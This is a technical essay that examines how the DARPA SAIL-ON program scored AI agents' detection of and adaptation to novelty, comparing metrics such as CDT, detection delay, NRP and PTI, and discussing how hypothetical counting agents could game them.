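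A second, more demanding protocol required the agent to sort unfamiliar images into groups and treat each group as a newly discovered class, so that kingfishers and herons, for example, would no longer share one "unknown" label. DARPA's evaluation didn't use this protocol, according to DARPA SAIL-ON's *Continuous Open-set Novelty Detection, Discovery, Adaptation (CONDDA)*.

### Did some trials contain no change?

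The evaluators' software and notation allowed for trials with no change, but the published protocol seems to rule them out, and the 2021 Monopoly results don't include any.

Two sources suggest that a trial could stay ordinary from beginning to end. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics* uses level 0 for the ordinary domain and defines the later part of a trial as coming from level 0 or above, which would allow a trial with no change. However, the same page gives the novelty levels for an evaluation as 1 to 3, which would exclude such a trial. WSU's public package also includes level 0 among its settings for building an experiment, and an earlier demonstration version supplied only level-0 data. This doesn't show that evaluators scored agents on ordinary trials, since a user could run them to check that an agent worked.

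Pinto and colleagues, however, assume that agents know exactly one change will occur in each trial. If that was true, a trial with no change would have contradicted what the agents had been told. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues include a "None" row in their results table, but it gives the win rate in the games before novelty appeared and has no detection score.

In the program's scoring, a false alarm is a report of change during the ordinary opening of a trial, so an agent has more chances to raise one when the opening is longer. If an agent has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm in any ordinary game, it will raise at least one in about 17% of trials that open with nine ordinary games and about 87% of trials that open with 100. A low false-alarm percentage from short openings therefore doesn't show that an agent could run for months in an unchanged world without a false alarm.

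An agent that knows a change is certain can also exploit that fact. In the 2021 Monopoly format, an agent could have ignored the board, waited until game 100 and announced a change. It would have had a perfect percentage of correct detections and no false alarms, though its long detection delay would have revealed the strategy.

There is no sign that any team built an agent that always waited until game 100 to announce a change, and Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent missed many of the changes it faced. But a milder version could arise unintentionally if an agent needed less evidence to announce a change as the trial went on. Evaluators could catch both by including trials with no change and telling agents only that a change might occur. An agent that always announced a change at game 100 would then raise a false alarm in every unchanged trial.

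## How were detection, delay and false alarms scored?

The evaluators counted the trials in which the agent first reported a change after the change point, those in which it reported one too early, and those in which it never reported one. For the first group, the successful trials, they also counted how many novel instances passed before the report.

Suppose an agent completes *N* trials. In *C* of them, the correctly detected trials, it reports a change after the change point and never before it. In *F* of them, the false-alarm trials, it reports a change at least once during the ordinary opening. Pinto and colleagues define three scores from these counts:

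- CDT = *C* / *N*
- false-alarm share = *F* / *N*
- detection delay = (sum of *d* over the correctly detected trials) / *C*

Here *d* is the number of novel instances that pass before the agent's first report, so an agent that reports on the first novel instance has a *d* of 0. If *C* is zero, the delay is undefined.

An agent can't correct a false alarm by reporting again after the change. Each trial contains only one change, so an agent that reports before the change has already given its answer incorrectly.

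Suppose a Monopoly agent plays ten trials. It correctly detects the change in six, with delays of 2, 4, 4, 6, 10 and 10 games. It raises a false alarm in two trials and reports nothing in the other two. Its CDT is 60%, its false-alarm share is 20%, and its average delay is 36/6, or 6 games.

Now suppose an agent rarely reports changes. In ten trials, it reports a change in two, one game late each time, and reports nothing in the other eight. It has no false alarms and an average delay of only 1 game, so it looks much better on those two scores. But the average delay leaves out the eight trials in which it missed the change. Only its CDT of 20% shows the problem, which is why Holder and colleagues read the three scores together.

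In *NovPhy*, the Angry Birds testbed, a program called Pig Shooter only ever aims straight at the pigs. It correctly detected about 15% of changes, the lowest share of any program whose detection the testbed measured, but it also had the shortest delay. Its detection module looked for shifts in how often it passed levels. Its pass rate rarely shifted, but when it did, the module reported a change quickly.

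*Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model* tests a detector on simulated outbreaks and corrects for this by reporting an "adjusted timeliness", which counts any missed outbreak as a delay of 28 days. If each Monopoly trial has 20 novel games, evaluators could likewise count every miss as a delay of 20 games. With false-alarm trials left out, the average delay would rise from 6 to 9.5 games for the agent with six detections and from 1 to 16.2 for the timid agent, which would no longer look faster.

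Pinto and colleagues generally prefer a slow agent with a high CDT to a fast one with a low CDT, because the slow agent's builders can work on speed later. That makes sense for a research program, but someone who has to use the agent now might disagree. If each instance is a mission against missiles with a longer range than before, a delay of 50 means 50 missions flown on the old assumptions.

Part of the delay may also be unavoidable. If the rent on Boardwalk changes, an agent that watches only the rents players pay can't notice until someone lands there. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) therefore measures delay from when the novelty first becomes observable. SAIL-ON measured it from the change point, so a long delay could mean that the agent was slow or that the change took a while to become observable. The human players in *NovPhy* took slightly longer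 to report changes that they could discover only by interacting with the game.

### The same scores under different names

The names vary from one SAIL-ON source to another:

| Score | Holder and colleagues | Pinto and colleagues | DARPA SAIL-ON | *NovPhy* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly detected trials | CDT | CDT | M2 | CDT |
| False-alarm trials | FP | WDT | M2.1 | none |
| Detection delay | FN-CDT | IDN | M1 | DD |

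"FP" is the easiest abbreviation to misread because its meaning varies between papers. Holder and colleagues use it for the share of trials that contain a false alarm, while Pinto and colleagues use it in their formulas for the number of ordinary instances within one trial that the agent wrongly flags. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues report their Monopoly results as "NDA (%)", which is probably the same kind of figure as CDT.

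*NovPhy* also counts delay one higher than Pinto and colleagues do, because it includes the level on which the agent reports. Its best possible delay is therefore 1, and the human players' delay of 1.07 would be 0.07 by Pinto and colleagues' count. Statisticians count delay in both ways too. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of methods for spotting changes in a stream of data, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) note that Gary Lorden's classic definition counts one unit of delay even when a detector reports at the change point, and they drop that extra unit.

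In the software for the image and video domains, documented in DARPA SAIL-ON's *Source code for sail_on_client.evaluate.metrics*, the function that measures delay returns 1 both for an agent that reports the change immediately and for one that never reports it. This doesn't distort the average if the evaluators remove the misses first, as the program's definition of delay requires. Anyone who reuses the function without that step could rank an agent that never reports a change first.

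The two measures of delay also differ when an agent reports a change and then goes back to labeling novel images as ordinary. Suppose it misses two novel images, reports a change on the third, labels the next five novel images as ordinary, and then reports a change again. Pinto and colleagues stop counting at the first correct report, so the delay is 2. The formula in DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics* counts every novel instance the agent labels as ordinary, which gives 7. The two agree only if an agent that has reported a change keeps reporting it until the trial ends.

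In the military domain, Chadwick and colleagues planned to use CDT and IDN under those names. They also planned a mission score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and took a full score to mean that the agent had detected the novelty. But a jet could succeed without detecting the novelty if its route happened to avoid the longer-range missiles, so a separate detection score is more informative.

### Why not use accuracy?

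Researchers usually score a detector by treating every instance as a separate yes-or-no question, in this case "Is this instance novel?" The standard measures are:

- accuracy, the share of all instances that the agent labels correctly
- recall, the share of novel instances that it flags
- precision, the share of flagged instances that really are novel
- F1, a kind of average of precision and recall that is low if either is low
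- balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of ordinary instances that the agent correctly leaves unflagged

Pinto and colleagues argue that all five can mislead when the instances come in a fixed order with a single change. One problem is the mix of ordinary and novel instances. If a trial has 10 ordinary levels followed by 100 novel ones, an agent that flags every level has detected nothing, but its accuracy and precision are 91%, its recall is 100% and its F1 is 95%. Balanced accuracy corrects for the mix and gives this agent 50%, the same as an agent that never flags anything. Pinto and colleagues think both should get zero, as they do under CDT.

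A later false alarm also scores better on these measures, which makes little sense here. If the agent raises its alarm on the tenth ordinary level instead of the first and then keeps flagging, its accuracy rises from 91% to 99%. The improvement is due to luck, because the agent did not know that the change was one level away.

The measures also don't show how long the agent took to detect the change. An agent that flags 90 of the 100 novel levels has a recall of 90%, whether it missed the first ten or flagged the first one and missed ten later.

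Precision is undefined when an agent flags nothing, because the calculation divides by zero. One such trial would leave the average precision and F1 undefined for the whole trial-set, so SAIL-ON's code enters zero instead.

### The Angry Birds test

Pinto and colleagues compared the measures on two agents built to handle novelty, which they call A and B. Each agent faced 18 novelties with 50 trials apiece. A trial had 10 to 20 ordinary levels and then 100 novel ones. Four of the ten results they print show the differences well:

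| Agent and novelty | Accuracy | Recall | F1 | CDT | False-alarm trials | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, novelty 15 | 93% | 93% | 96% | 84% | 16% | 8.83 |
| B, novelty 15 | 93% | 92% | 96% | 100% | 0% | 8.32 |
| A, novelty 1 | 16% | 10% | undefined | 0% | 10% | none |
| B, novelty 8 | 14% | 4% | undefined | 54% | 0% | 52.89 |

Accuracy and F1 do not distinguish the two agents on novelty 15, even though agent A raised a false alarm in 8 of its 50 trials and agent B raised none.

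On novelty 1, A never detected the change correctly, but its accuracy and recall are higher than B's on novelty 8, where B succeeded in 27 of 50 trials. Pinto and colleagues present this as a case where the standard measures are misleading. In the table, A's recall on novelty 1 exactly equals the share of its trials with a false alarm, probably because A raised a false alarm in five trials and then kept flagging every level to the end. Its recall would then be perfect in those five trials and zero in all the others.

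B's result on novelty 8 is less impressive than its CDT suggests, though, and Pinto and colleagues don't discuss why. In the 27 trials where B detected the change, its first correct report came after about 53 novel levels on average, which left 47. If B had kept reporting the change to the end of each of those trials, its recall would have been about 25%. Its recall was 4%, so it flagged only about 200 levels over all 50 trials, or roughly seven in each of the 27. B must usually have reported a change and then withdrawn the report.

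Pinto and colleagues assume that agents don't do this. If the assumption fails, they suggest a stricter count, which accepts a trial only if the agent keeps reporting the change until the end. On novelty 8, B's score under the stricter count would have been below 54%. Recall is a poor overall score for this kind of test, but here it shows a weakness that CDT doesn't. DARPA SAIL-ON's code calculates accuracy, precision, recall and F1 alongside the delay, which seems a sensible precaution.

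### How the scores relate to CUSUM and AMOC

Statisticians have studied how to detect sudden changes since at least the 1950s, and Pinto and colleagues considered two of their methods. One is the cumulative sum procedure (CUSUM), which adds up small pieces of evidence until the total is large enough to justify an alarm.

In the earlier example of a die that might be loaded, each six tripled the odds that it was loaded, and any other result multiplied them by 0.6. CUSUM adds up the logarithms of these numbers, so a six adds about 1.1 to the running total and any other result subtracts about 0.5. The total never drops below zero, so a long fair period can't push it so low that it hides a later change. With an alarm threshold of 3, three sixes in a row are enough to raise an alarm.

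In an example from Xie and colleagues, the average of a noisy signal rises at observation 500, by an amount too small to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raises the alarm 60 observations late. A threshold of 1 would allow a faster response, but it produces a false alarm at observation 112.

Pinto and colleagues say they can't use CUSUM directly because it detects shifts in an average, whereas their evaluation relies on a threshold that the agent provides. A simpler reason is that CUSUM detects changes, while CDT scores detections. An agent could run CUSUM on its own win rate, and the evaluators could score its reports with CDT. Basic CUSUM also requires knowing what the data will look like after the change, which the hidden novelties were designed to prevent.

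The activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) curve is a closer alternative. *A Bayesian approach for detecting a disease that is not being modeled* describes it as a plot of the expected time to detection against the false-positive rate. Each point comes from a different alarm threshold, so the curve shows how much faster detection becomes when more false alarms are allowed.

*Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) uses AMOC curves for rain gauges blocked by dust or debris. A blocked gauge reports zero rain, which is also the most common correct reading, so the operators need several days of evidence. They lose data if they wait too long, but the rate of false alarms also matters because each one may send a technician to clean a gauge that works.

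Under Pinto and colleagues' rule, one false alarm fails a trial. They reject the AMOC graph because they care only whether a trial contains a false alarm, not how many. Changing one axis would address this objection, since evaluators could plot delay against the share of trials with a false alarm. DARPA SAIL-ON's code already calculates the delay at nine thresholds, from 0.175 to 0.9, which would supply nine points for each agent.

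Without such a curve, it can be hard to tell whether an agent is better at detecting changes or just more cautious about reporting them. For example, an agent with a false-alarm share of 20% and a delay of 6 could be the same program as one with a false-alarm share of 5% and a delay of 9, run with a different threshold.

A measure that ignores thresholds isn't a substitute either, because a detector can separate novel cases from ordinary ones fairly well and still raise the alarm late. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of eight detectors, uses AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a novel case a higher score than an ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. When the disturbance was a lag in what the agent observed, the detector with the best AUROC (0.697) took 323 steps on average to raise an alarm. The fastest took 73 steps, but its AUROC was only 0.533.

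### Does the length of a trial affect the scores?

The CDT and delay that a given agent should expect depend on trial length and on the number of ordinary and novel instances, as a few calculations that Pinto and colleagues don't make will show. They say that both measures are independent of these factors, but that is true only of the arithmetic, in which every trial counts once however long it is.

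A longer ordinary opening also lowers the highest CDT an agent can reach, because it allows more false alarms. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm on any ordinary instance, independently of the others. It will raise at least one in about 10% of trials that open with 10 ordinary instances (1 − 0.99¹⁰). With 50, that rises to about 39% of trials, so its CDT can't be higher than about 61% even if it detects every change instantly.

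The number of novel instances per trial also affects CDT and average delay. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of detecting a subtle change on each novel instance and never raises a false alarm. With 40 novel instances per trial, its expected CDT is 55% and its average delay is about 17 instances. With 100, its CDT rises to 87% and its average delay doubles to about 34. The delay rises even though the agent is no slower, because the average now includes late detections that would have been misses in the shorter trials.

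This complicates *NovPhy*'s comparison of people and programs. The people played 1 to 4 ordinary levels followed by 4 novel ones, while the programs played 1 to 40 ordinary levels followed by 40 novel ones. The people therefore had far fewer chances to raise a false alarm, and their delay could not exceed 3 missed levels. They were probably still much better at detecting changes, because they correctly detected 96% of them, nearly always on the first novel level. But the size of the gap depends partly on the trial lengths.

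Statisticians have long known about this problem. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that when the change point is fixed but unknown, the probability of a false alarm "is not well defined". The usual alternative is the average time until a false alarm when no change ever occurs. For the agent with a 1% chance per instance, that average is 100 instances, from which a reader can work out the risk for an opening of any length. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) describes another option, the probability of a false alarm within a window of stated length. An evaluator could report, for example, that an agent raises a false alarm in 10% of windows of 10 ordinary instances.

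It also helps to measure an agent's ability to detect changes separately from its false alarms. The Monopoly agent with a CDT of 60% reached the change point without a false alarm in eight of its ten trials, and detected the change in six of those eight, or 75%. Dividing CDT by the share of trials without a false alarm gives this figure for any agent. For agent A on Angry Birds novelty 15, this gives 84/84, or 100%. A detected the change in every trial without a false alarm, so its builders only needed to fix its false alarms.

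*Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) builds a theory around a similar quantity, the probability that a detector raises an alarm within a set window after a change, given that it raised none beforehand. It controls false alarms separately, through the average time until a false alarm when nothing changes.

### An agent that only counts

In the Angry Birds test, the change always came after 10 to 20 ordinary levels. An agent that ignored the game and reported a change on level 21 of every trial would have a CDT of 100% and no false alarms, because it would never report before the change. Its delay would be 0 levels when the trial opened with 20 ordinary levels and 10 when it opened with 10. If all the lengths were equally likely, the average delay would be 5.

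Of the ten results that Pinto and colleagues report, only agent B's on novelty 14 is better, with a CDT of 100% and a delay of 4.30. In the 2021 Monopoly format, a long delay would have shown that an agent was waiting for the last game. Here, the range of change points is so narrow that the delay looks excellent.

A and B clearly weren't doing this. An agent that only counts would score the same on every novelty, apart from small differences in the change points, but B's average delay ranged from about 4 levels to about 53. A team would also have had to learn or guess the upper limit of the range.

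The narrow range still makes some results hard to interpret. On novelty 8, B typically raised its first alarm more than 60 levels into the trial. No trial stayed unchanged past level 20, so we can't tell whether B would have raised alarms that late in an unchanged game.

Steady random noise is unlikely to explain B's alarms. After the change, B raised a first alarm on about 0.7% of the levels where it hadn't yet reported. At that rate, it should have raised about four to seven false alarms over the ordinary levels of its 50 trials, but it raised none. However, if B simply became more likely to raise an alarm as a trial went on, that would fit the numbers about as well as real detection.

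Hiding the change point is a partial safeguard against agents that only count levels, but it works only if the agent's builders can't guess the range of possible change points. Holder and colleagues report that SAIL-ON repeated trials with different change points. This helps more when the points are further apart. If the ordinary opening could last anywhere from 10 to 110 levels with equal probability, an agent that only counts would have to wait until level 111 to be sure of avoiding false alarms, and its average delay would be 50 levels. If it reported a change on level 61 instead, it would raise a false alarm in about half of its trials.

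Widening the range makes some openings longer, which also gives honest agents more time to raise false alarms. An agent with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each level would spoil about 14% of trials when openings last 10 to 20 levels, and about 43% when they last 10 to 110. Evaluators who widen the range should therefore not compare new scores directly with old ones.

Adding trials with no change would be a stronger safeguard, because an agent that only counts would fail all of them. If these trials are as long as the others, they would also show whether an agent like B tends to raise alarms late in a trial regardless of what happens. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* similarly measures false positives in the unchanged environment.

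Evaluators would have to score trials without a change separately. CDT requires a correct report of a change, so an agent that correctly reported no change would get the same zero as one that missed a change.

Research on data streams provides an earlier example of how a detector can appear useful without detecting changes. In that field, a classifier labels a continuous flow of records, and a drift detector signals when the pattern has changed so that the classifier can discard what it has learned and start again. Researchers often judge the detector by the classifier's accuracy, but *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017) shows that a "non-change detector" can improve accuracy in this kind of evaluation.

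In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) found something similar when they restarted classifiers on a fixed schedule. On a stream of electricity data, a simple classifier was right 76.3% of the time without restarts and about 82% of the time with either of two popular drift detectors. Restarting it on the schedule without a detector raised its accuracy to 86.3%. Two other detectors did slightly better than the schedule.

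CDT avoids that mistake because it is based directly on the agent's reports rather than inferred from its performance. Evaluators could guard against an agent that only counts by running one through the same trials and publishing its scores as a reference.

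## How was performance after the change scored?

The evaluators compared an agent's performance after the change with the baseline agent's, the ordinary program that had no way to handle novelty. One score used the baseline's results from before the change, and another used its results from after the change.

Detection scores don't measure how well an agent copes with a change. A Monopoly agent could report the extra dice in the first novel game and still lose every game that follows. In its 2019 call, DARPA therefore asked for separate measures of how well an agent identifies a change and how well it responds.

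"Performance" meant the share of games won in Monopoly, the share of correct labels in image recognition, and the game score in Angry Birds. These measures can't be averaged directly, so evaluators divided each agent's result by the baseline's. This removed the units and let them use the same formulas in every domain.

### NRP and PTI

Holder and colleagues give the program's final definitions of novelty reaction performance (NRP) and performance task improvement (PTI):

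- NRP = *A* / *B*(before)
- PTI = *A* / (*A* + *B*(after))

Here *A* is the agent's average performance after the change, and *B* is the baseline agent's average performance before or after it.

Suppose the baseline wins 60% of Monopoly games before the change and 30% after it, and the agent wins 45% after it. The agent's NRP is 45/60, or 0.75, and its PTI is 45/(45 + 30), or 0.60. The NRP is below 1 because the agent did worse after the change than the baseline did before it, and the PTI is above 0.5 because the agent did better than the baseline after the change.

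A PTI of 0.5 means that the agent and the baseline perform equally well after the change. Dividing PTI by one minus PTI gives the agent's performance as a multiple of the baseline's, so 0.60 means the agent performs 1.5 times as well and 0.75 means three times as well. Despite its name, PTI doesn't measure whether the agent improves over time.

Holder and colleagues list five versions of the two scores, which differ in how much of the novel phase they cover:

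| Score | Compares the agent with | Novel instances counted |
|---|---|---|
| ONRP (overall NRP) | Baseline before the change | All |
| INRP (initial NRP) | Baseline before the change | First 10% |
| OPTI (overall PTI) | Baseline after the change | All |
| IPTI (initial PTI) | Baseline after the change | First 10% |
| APTI (asymptotic PTI) | Baseline after the change | Last 10% |

"Asymptotic" refers to the level at which an agent's performance settles once it has had time to learn.

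The versions matter when an agent learns gradually. Suppose an agent wins 30% of the first ten novel games, improves steadily to 60% in the last ten, and averages 45% overall, while the baseline stays at 30%. The agent's INRP is 0.5 and its ONRP is 0.75. Its PTI is 0.5 at the start, 0.60 overall and 0.67 at the end.

By the last ten games, this agent wins as often as the baseline did before the change, so it has fully recovered. The five scores don't show this directly because they don't include an NRP for the last 10%. A reader who saw only the ONRP of 0.75 might conclude that the agent never fully recovered.

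### Changes that make the task easier

Now suppose the change makes Monopoly easier for the tested player, perhaps because it confuses the opponents. The baseline's win rate rises from 60% to 80%. An agent that doesn't adapt wins 78% of its games.

The agent's NRP is 78/60, or 1.3, which looks like an excellent reaction, but NRP doesn't correct for the game becoming easier. PTI does, by comparing the agent with a program that has no means of handling novelty. That program did slightly better, so the agent's PTI is 78/158, or 0.49.

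Pinto and colleagues sort novelties into three categories to describe this problem. In each case, they compare the best performance that any agent could achieve after the change with the baseline's performance before it:

- In a bonus novelty, the best agents can do better than the baseline did before.
- In a neutral novelty, they can do about as well.
- In a hazard novelty, even the best agents do worse.

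An agent's NRP cannot exceed 1 in a hazard novelty, however well it adapts, but may exceed 1 in a bonus novelty even if the agent does not adapt. NRP can therefore rank agents that faced the same change, but an agent with an NRP of 0.8 on a hazard may have reacted better than one with 1.2 on a bonus.

The categories are hard to apply because nobody knows how well the best possible agent would do, and Pinto and colleagues give no method for estimating it. The baseline's results alone aren't enough to classify a change. In the example where the baseline falls from 60% to 30%, a cleverer player might exploit the new rules and win 80%, which would make the change a bonus.

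PTI scores are also hard to compare across different changes. An agent that wins every game has a PTI of only 0.56 if the baseline still wins 80% of games, while an agent that wins 20% has a PTI of 0.67 if the baseline wins 10%. High PTI scores are therefore easiest to get on changes that make the baseline perform very badly.

### Did the agent improve, or was it good from the start?

Pinto and colleagues propose another score, double-ended novelty reaction performance (DNRP), which leaves out the baseline and compares the agent's own early and late results:

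- DNRP = late performance / (early performance + late performance)

Both figures come from the novel phase. The agent that goes from 30% to 60% has a DNRP of 60/90, or 0.67. A DNRP above 0.5 means the agent improved after the change.

A DNRP near 0.5 is ambiguous. The agent may never have adapted, or it may have adapted so quickly that its results were already good in the early games. Here are four invented Monopoly agents, all measured against a baseline that falls from 60% to 30%:

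| Agent | Wins before | Early wins after | Late wins after | ONRP | OPTI | DNRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary player, never adapts | 60% | 30% | 30% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary player, adapts at once | 60% | 45% | 45% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary player, learns gradually | 60% | 30% | 60% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Very strong player, never adapts | 90% | 45% | 45% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

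PTI distinguishes the ordinary player that never adapts from the one that adapts immediately. Pinto and colleagues recommend reading DNRP alongside a score like this.

But the very strong player gets the same three scores as the player that adapts at once. The change halved the very strong player's wins, as it did the baseline's, and the player did not adapt. It scores well only because it started far ahead of the baseline. Holder and colleagues expect an agent to play at least as well as the baseline before the change, which allows a large head start.

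An agent can also do well from the first novel game because it is resilient, meaning that its design doesn't depend on the changed rule. To tell these cases apart, evaluators need the agent's results from before the change and a run of the same agent with its adaptation switched off.

### The Angry Birds results

Pinto and colleagues applied the scores to agents A and B, the two from their Angry Birds detection test. They used the first ten and last ten of the 100 novel levels as the early and late periods.

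Their definitions differ from the program's final ones. They calculate NRP as a share, *A* / (*A* + *B*(before)), so an agent that matches the baseline's earlier performance scores 0.5 instead of 1. Their asymptotic novelty reaction performance (ANRP) has the same formula as APTI.

They report eight results. The last column of the table, an estimate calculated from their scores, compares the baseline's own performance at the end of the novel phase with its performance before the change.

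| Agent and novelty | Category | NRP (share) | ANRP | DNRP | Baseline's late score, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, novelty 2 | Bonus | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 | about 110% |
| B, novelty 2 | Bonus | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.50 | about 110% |
| A, novelty 4 | Bonus | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 | about 100% |
| B, novelty 14 | Bonus | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.49 | about 50% |
| B, novelty 1 | Neutral | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | about 100% |
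| B, novelty 18 | Neutral | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.49 | about 50% |
| A, novelty 15 | Hazard | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | unknown |
| B, novelty 15 | Hazard | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.50 | about 5% |

On novelty 15, agent B's NRP of 0.12 means that it scored about 14% of what the baseline had scored before the change (0.12/0.88). Its ANRP of 0.74 means that its late score was about 2.8 times the baseline's late score (0.74/0.26). Its DNRP of 0.50 suggests that its late score was close to its average, so the baseline must have kept about 5% of its earlier score (14%/2.8). These figures are rough because the published scores are rounded averages over many trials. A's and B's separate results on novelty 2 lead to the same estimate for the baseline, which gives some support to the method.

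On novelty 15, B did almost three times as well as ordinary programs but still lost about six-sevenths of the ordinary score. Agent A scored essentially nothing. Pinto and colleagues conclude from the ANRP that B adapted, but I think the numbers support only the weaker claim that B coped better than the baseline. B's DNRP shows no improvement during the novel phase, so B may have adapted within the first few levels, or the change may have hurt its usual way of playing less.

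Novelty 2, for example, made the task easier. Agent A's NRP is above 0.5, so A did better after the change than the baseline did before it. But the baseline improved by even more, so A's ANRP is 0.49.

On novelty 14, the baseline lost about half of its score, even though Pinto and colleagues classify the change as a bonus. Their definition allows this as long as some agent could score higher than the baseline did before the change. B came close to the baseline's earlier score, but no agent in the printed results reached it.

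DNRP's ambiguity also affects how the paper interprets the results. B's DNRP is 0.50 on novelty 1 and 0.49 on novelty 18. The paper takes the first score as a lack of improvement, but the second as a sign that B adapted as soon as the change came, because B's ANRP on novelty 18 is 0.57. B could equally have been resilient to novelty 18.

The clearest evidence of learning in the table is agent A's result on novelty 4. Its DNRP of 0.53 means its late scores were roughly 13% higher than its early ones, and the difference from 0.5 was statistically significant. Even so, A only caught up with the baseline.

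Two agents and 18 novelties give 36 results. Pinto and colleagues chose these eight to illustrate how the scores behave, so the average of the eight wouldn't measure how good either agent was overall.

### One name, several formulas

SAIL-ON sources use "NRP" for at least three different calculations. The table applies each one to the same example, in which the baseline and the agent both win 60% of games before the change and the agent wins 45% after it.

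| Source | What it calls NRP | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Holder and colleagues | Agent after, divided by baseline before | 0.75 |
| Gopalakrishnan and colleagues | The same, using win ratios | 0.75 |
| Pinto and colleagues | Agent after, as a share of agent after plus baseline before | 0.43 |
| Kejriwal and Thomas | Percentage change in the agent's own win ratio | 25% drop |

DARPA SAIL-ON's *Source code for sail_on_client.evaluate.document_transcription* scores text transcription using the same ratio as Holder and colleagues but multiplies it by 100, which would give 75.

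An NRP of 0.60 therefore means that the agent did 1.5 times as well as the baseline had done before the change if the paper defines NRP as a share, but 40% worse if the paper defines it as a ratio.

The definition of the asymptotic score, APTI, also varies. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics* defines OPTI as a share, so equal performance gives 0.5, but its formula for APTI is a plain ratio, so equal performance gives 1. This may be a mistake, because the page describes the purpose of both scores in almost the same words. An APTI of 0.9 would mean performance slightly worse than the baseline under this formula, but nine times as good as the baseline under Holder and colleagues' definition.

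*Program Metrics* also defines the asymptotic period as the last 100 samples of a test, whereas Holder and colleagues use the last 10% of novel instances. The novel phase of the Angry Birds trials has 100 levels, so the first definition covers all of it and the second covers the last ten levels. A 40-game Monopoly tournament is too short for the first definition. The page was written for images, video and documents, where a test can contain far more samples, and it adds that the width of the period depends on the domain.

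On the same page, NRP is calculated over the asymptotic period. The agent that improves from 30% to 60% could therefore have an NRP close to 1, compared with an ONRP of 0.75.

Some of this variation probably comes from changes during the program. DARPA had planned mid-term evaluations partly to check whether its first metrics were reasonable.

A ratio *r* converts to a share of *r* / (1 + *r*), but this is exact only for a single trial. Suppose an agent does half as well as the baseline in one trial and twice as well in the next. The ratios, 0.5 and 2, average 1.25, which makes the agent look 25% better than the baseline. The corresponding shares, 1/3 and 2/3, average 0.5, which makes the two look equal. I find the second answer more sensible, which is a good reason to prefer shares when averaging over trials. Converting a published average ratio into an average share, or the reverse, requires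 the trial-by-trial results.

Comparing NRP across two SAIL-ON papers requires checking that both use the same formula, period and baseline. If any of these differs, it is safer to compare the underlying win rates or game scores.

### How strong was the baseline?

An agent can get a higher PTI because the evaluators chose a weaker baseline. If the agent wins 45% of games after the change and the baseline wins 30%, the agent's PTI is 0.60. The same agent would have a PTI of 0.75 against a baseline that wins only 15%.

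Holder and colleagues describe the baseline as state of the art, but some domains had no obvious candidate.

In one set of Monopoly evaluations, the baseline was a program with hand-written rules, such as targeting certain colors and always keeping some cash in reserve. The evaluators fixed its win rate at 65% for every calculation. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* reports that the tested agent's NRP after the change ranged from 113% to 152%. Unusually, these results also include an NRP for the period before the change. On the hard "interaction" novelties, the agent's NRP fell from 122% before the change to 113% after it, which means its win rate fell from about 79% to about 74%. Its NRP stayed above 100% because it still won more often than the baseline. Against a baseline that won 85% of games, the same 74% would have given an NRP of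 87%.

The team also ran its own experiments with the agent's novelty handling switched off. That version won 68% to 76% of games, depending on the type of novelty. Dividing those win rates by 65% gives NRPs of about 105% to 118%. The conditions differed from those in the official evaluation, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, but an agent that made no attempt to adapt would apparently have scored above 100%.

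The switched-off agent is a better baseline for measuring adaptation, because it has the same playing strength. On interaction novelties, it won 72.5% of games and the full agent won 89.6%. That is a large gain, at 17.1 percentage points, but it would be a PTI of only 0.55.

A fixed baseline also gives no result from after the change, so evaluators can't calculate PTI or tell whether a novelty made the game easier.

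In Angry Birds, Pinto and colleagues found no clear best program, so they used the average score of three entrants from the annual AI competition as the baseline: Data Lab, Naïve and Eagle's Wing. This average is always lower than the best program's score unless all three score the same. If the three programs scored 20, 30 and 70 points after a change, the baseline would be 40, and an exact copy of the best program would have a PTI of 0.64. The copy would appear to have adapted to the change when it was only better suited to it than the other two. Publishing each program's result would let readers check for this.

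Other researchers use different measures. *NovGrid* (2022), a set of simple grid-based worlds for testing reactions to novelty, measures how far an agent's performance is above that of an agent that acts at random. This shows how much skill remains after the change, but it is a low standard because nearly any trained program will beat random behavior. *NovelGym* (2024), a similar platform, subtracts the agent's performance immediately after the change from its performance before it. This avoids having to choose a baseline, but it can't distinguish a poor reaction from a harder task.

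### Scores near zero

Ratios become unstable when performance is close to zero. If the baseline wins 1% of games and the agent wins 3%, the agent's PTI is 0.75, the same as if the baseline had won 30% and the agent 90%. Over 100 games, the difference between 1% and 3% is two wins, which could easily be luck.

Short scoring periods make this worse. Pinto and colleagues calculate each score for every trial and then average the results, counting ANRP as zero whenever the agent's late performance is zero. In a 40-game Monopoly tournament with 31 novel games, the last 10% of the novel games is only about three games. Suppose the agent and the baseline are identical programs that each win 10% of games. In most tournaments, the agent would win none of its last three games and score zero. Its average ANRP would be about 0.23, when it should be 0.5. With a 30% win rate, the average would be 0.44.

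NRP is safer because the baseline normally does well before the change, but the ratio can still be undefined if a trial has too few ordinary games. With only four, a baseline that wins 60% of the time will lose them all in about one trial out of 40. The fixed 65% win rate in the Monopoly evaluations at least avoided this problem.

Evaluators can fix most of the problem by adding up the results of all trials before dividing. The two identical programs would then have an expected PTI close to 0.5, as long as there were enough trials for each to win some games.

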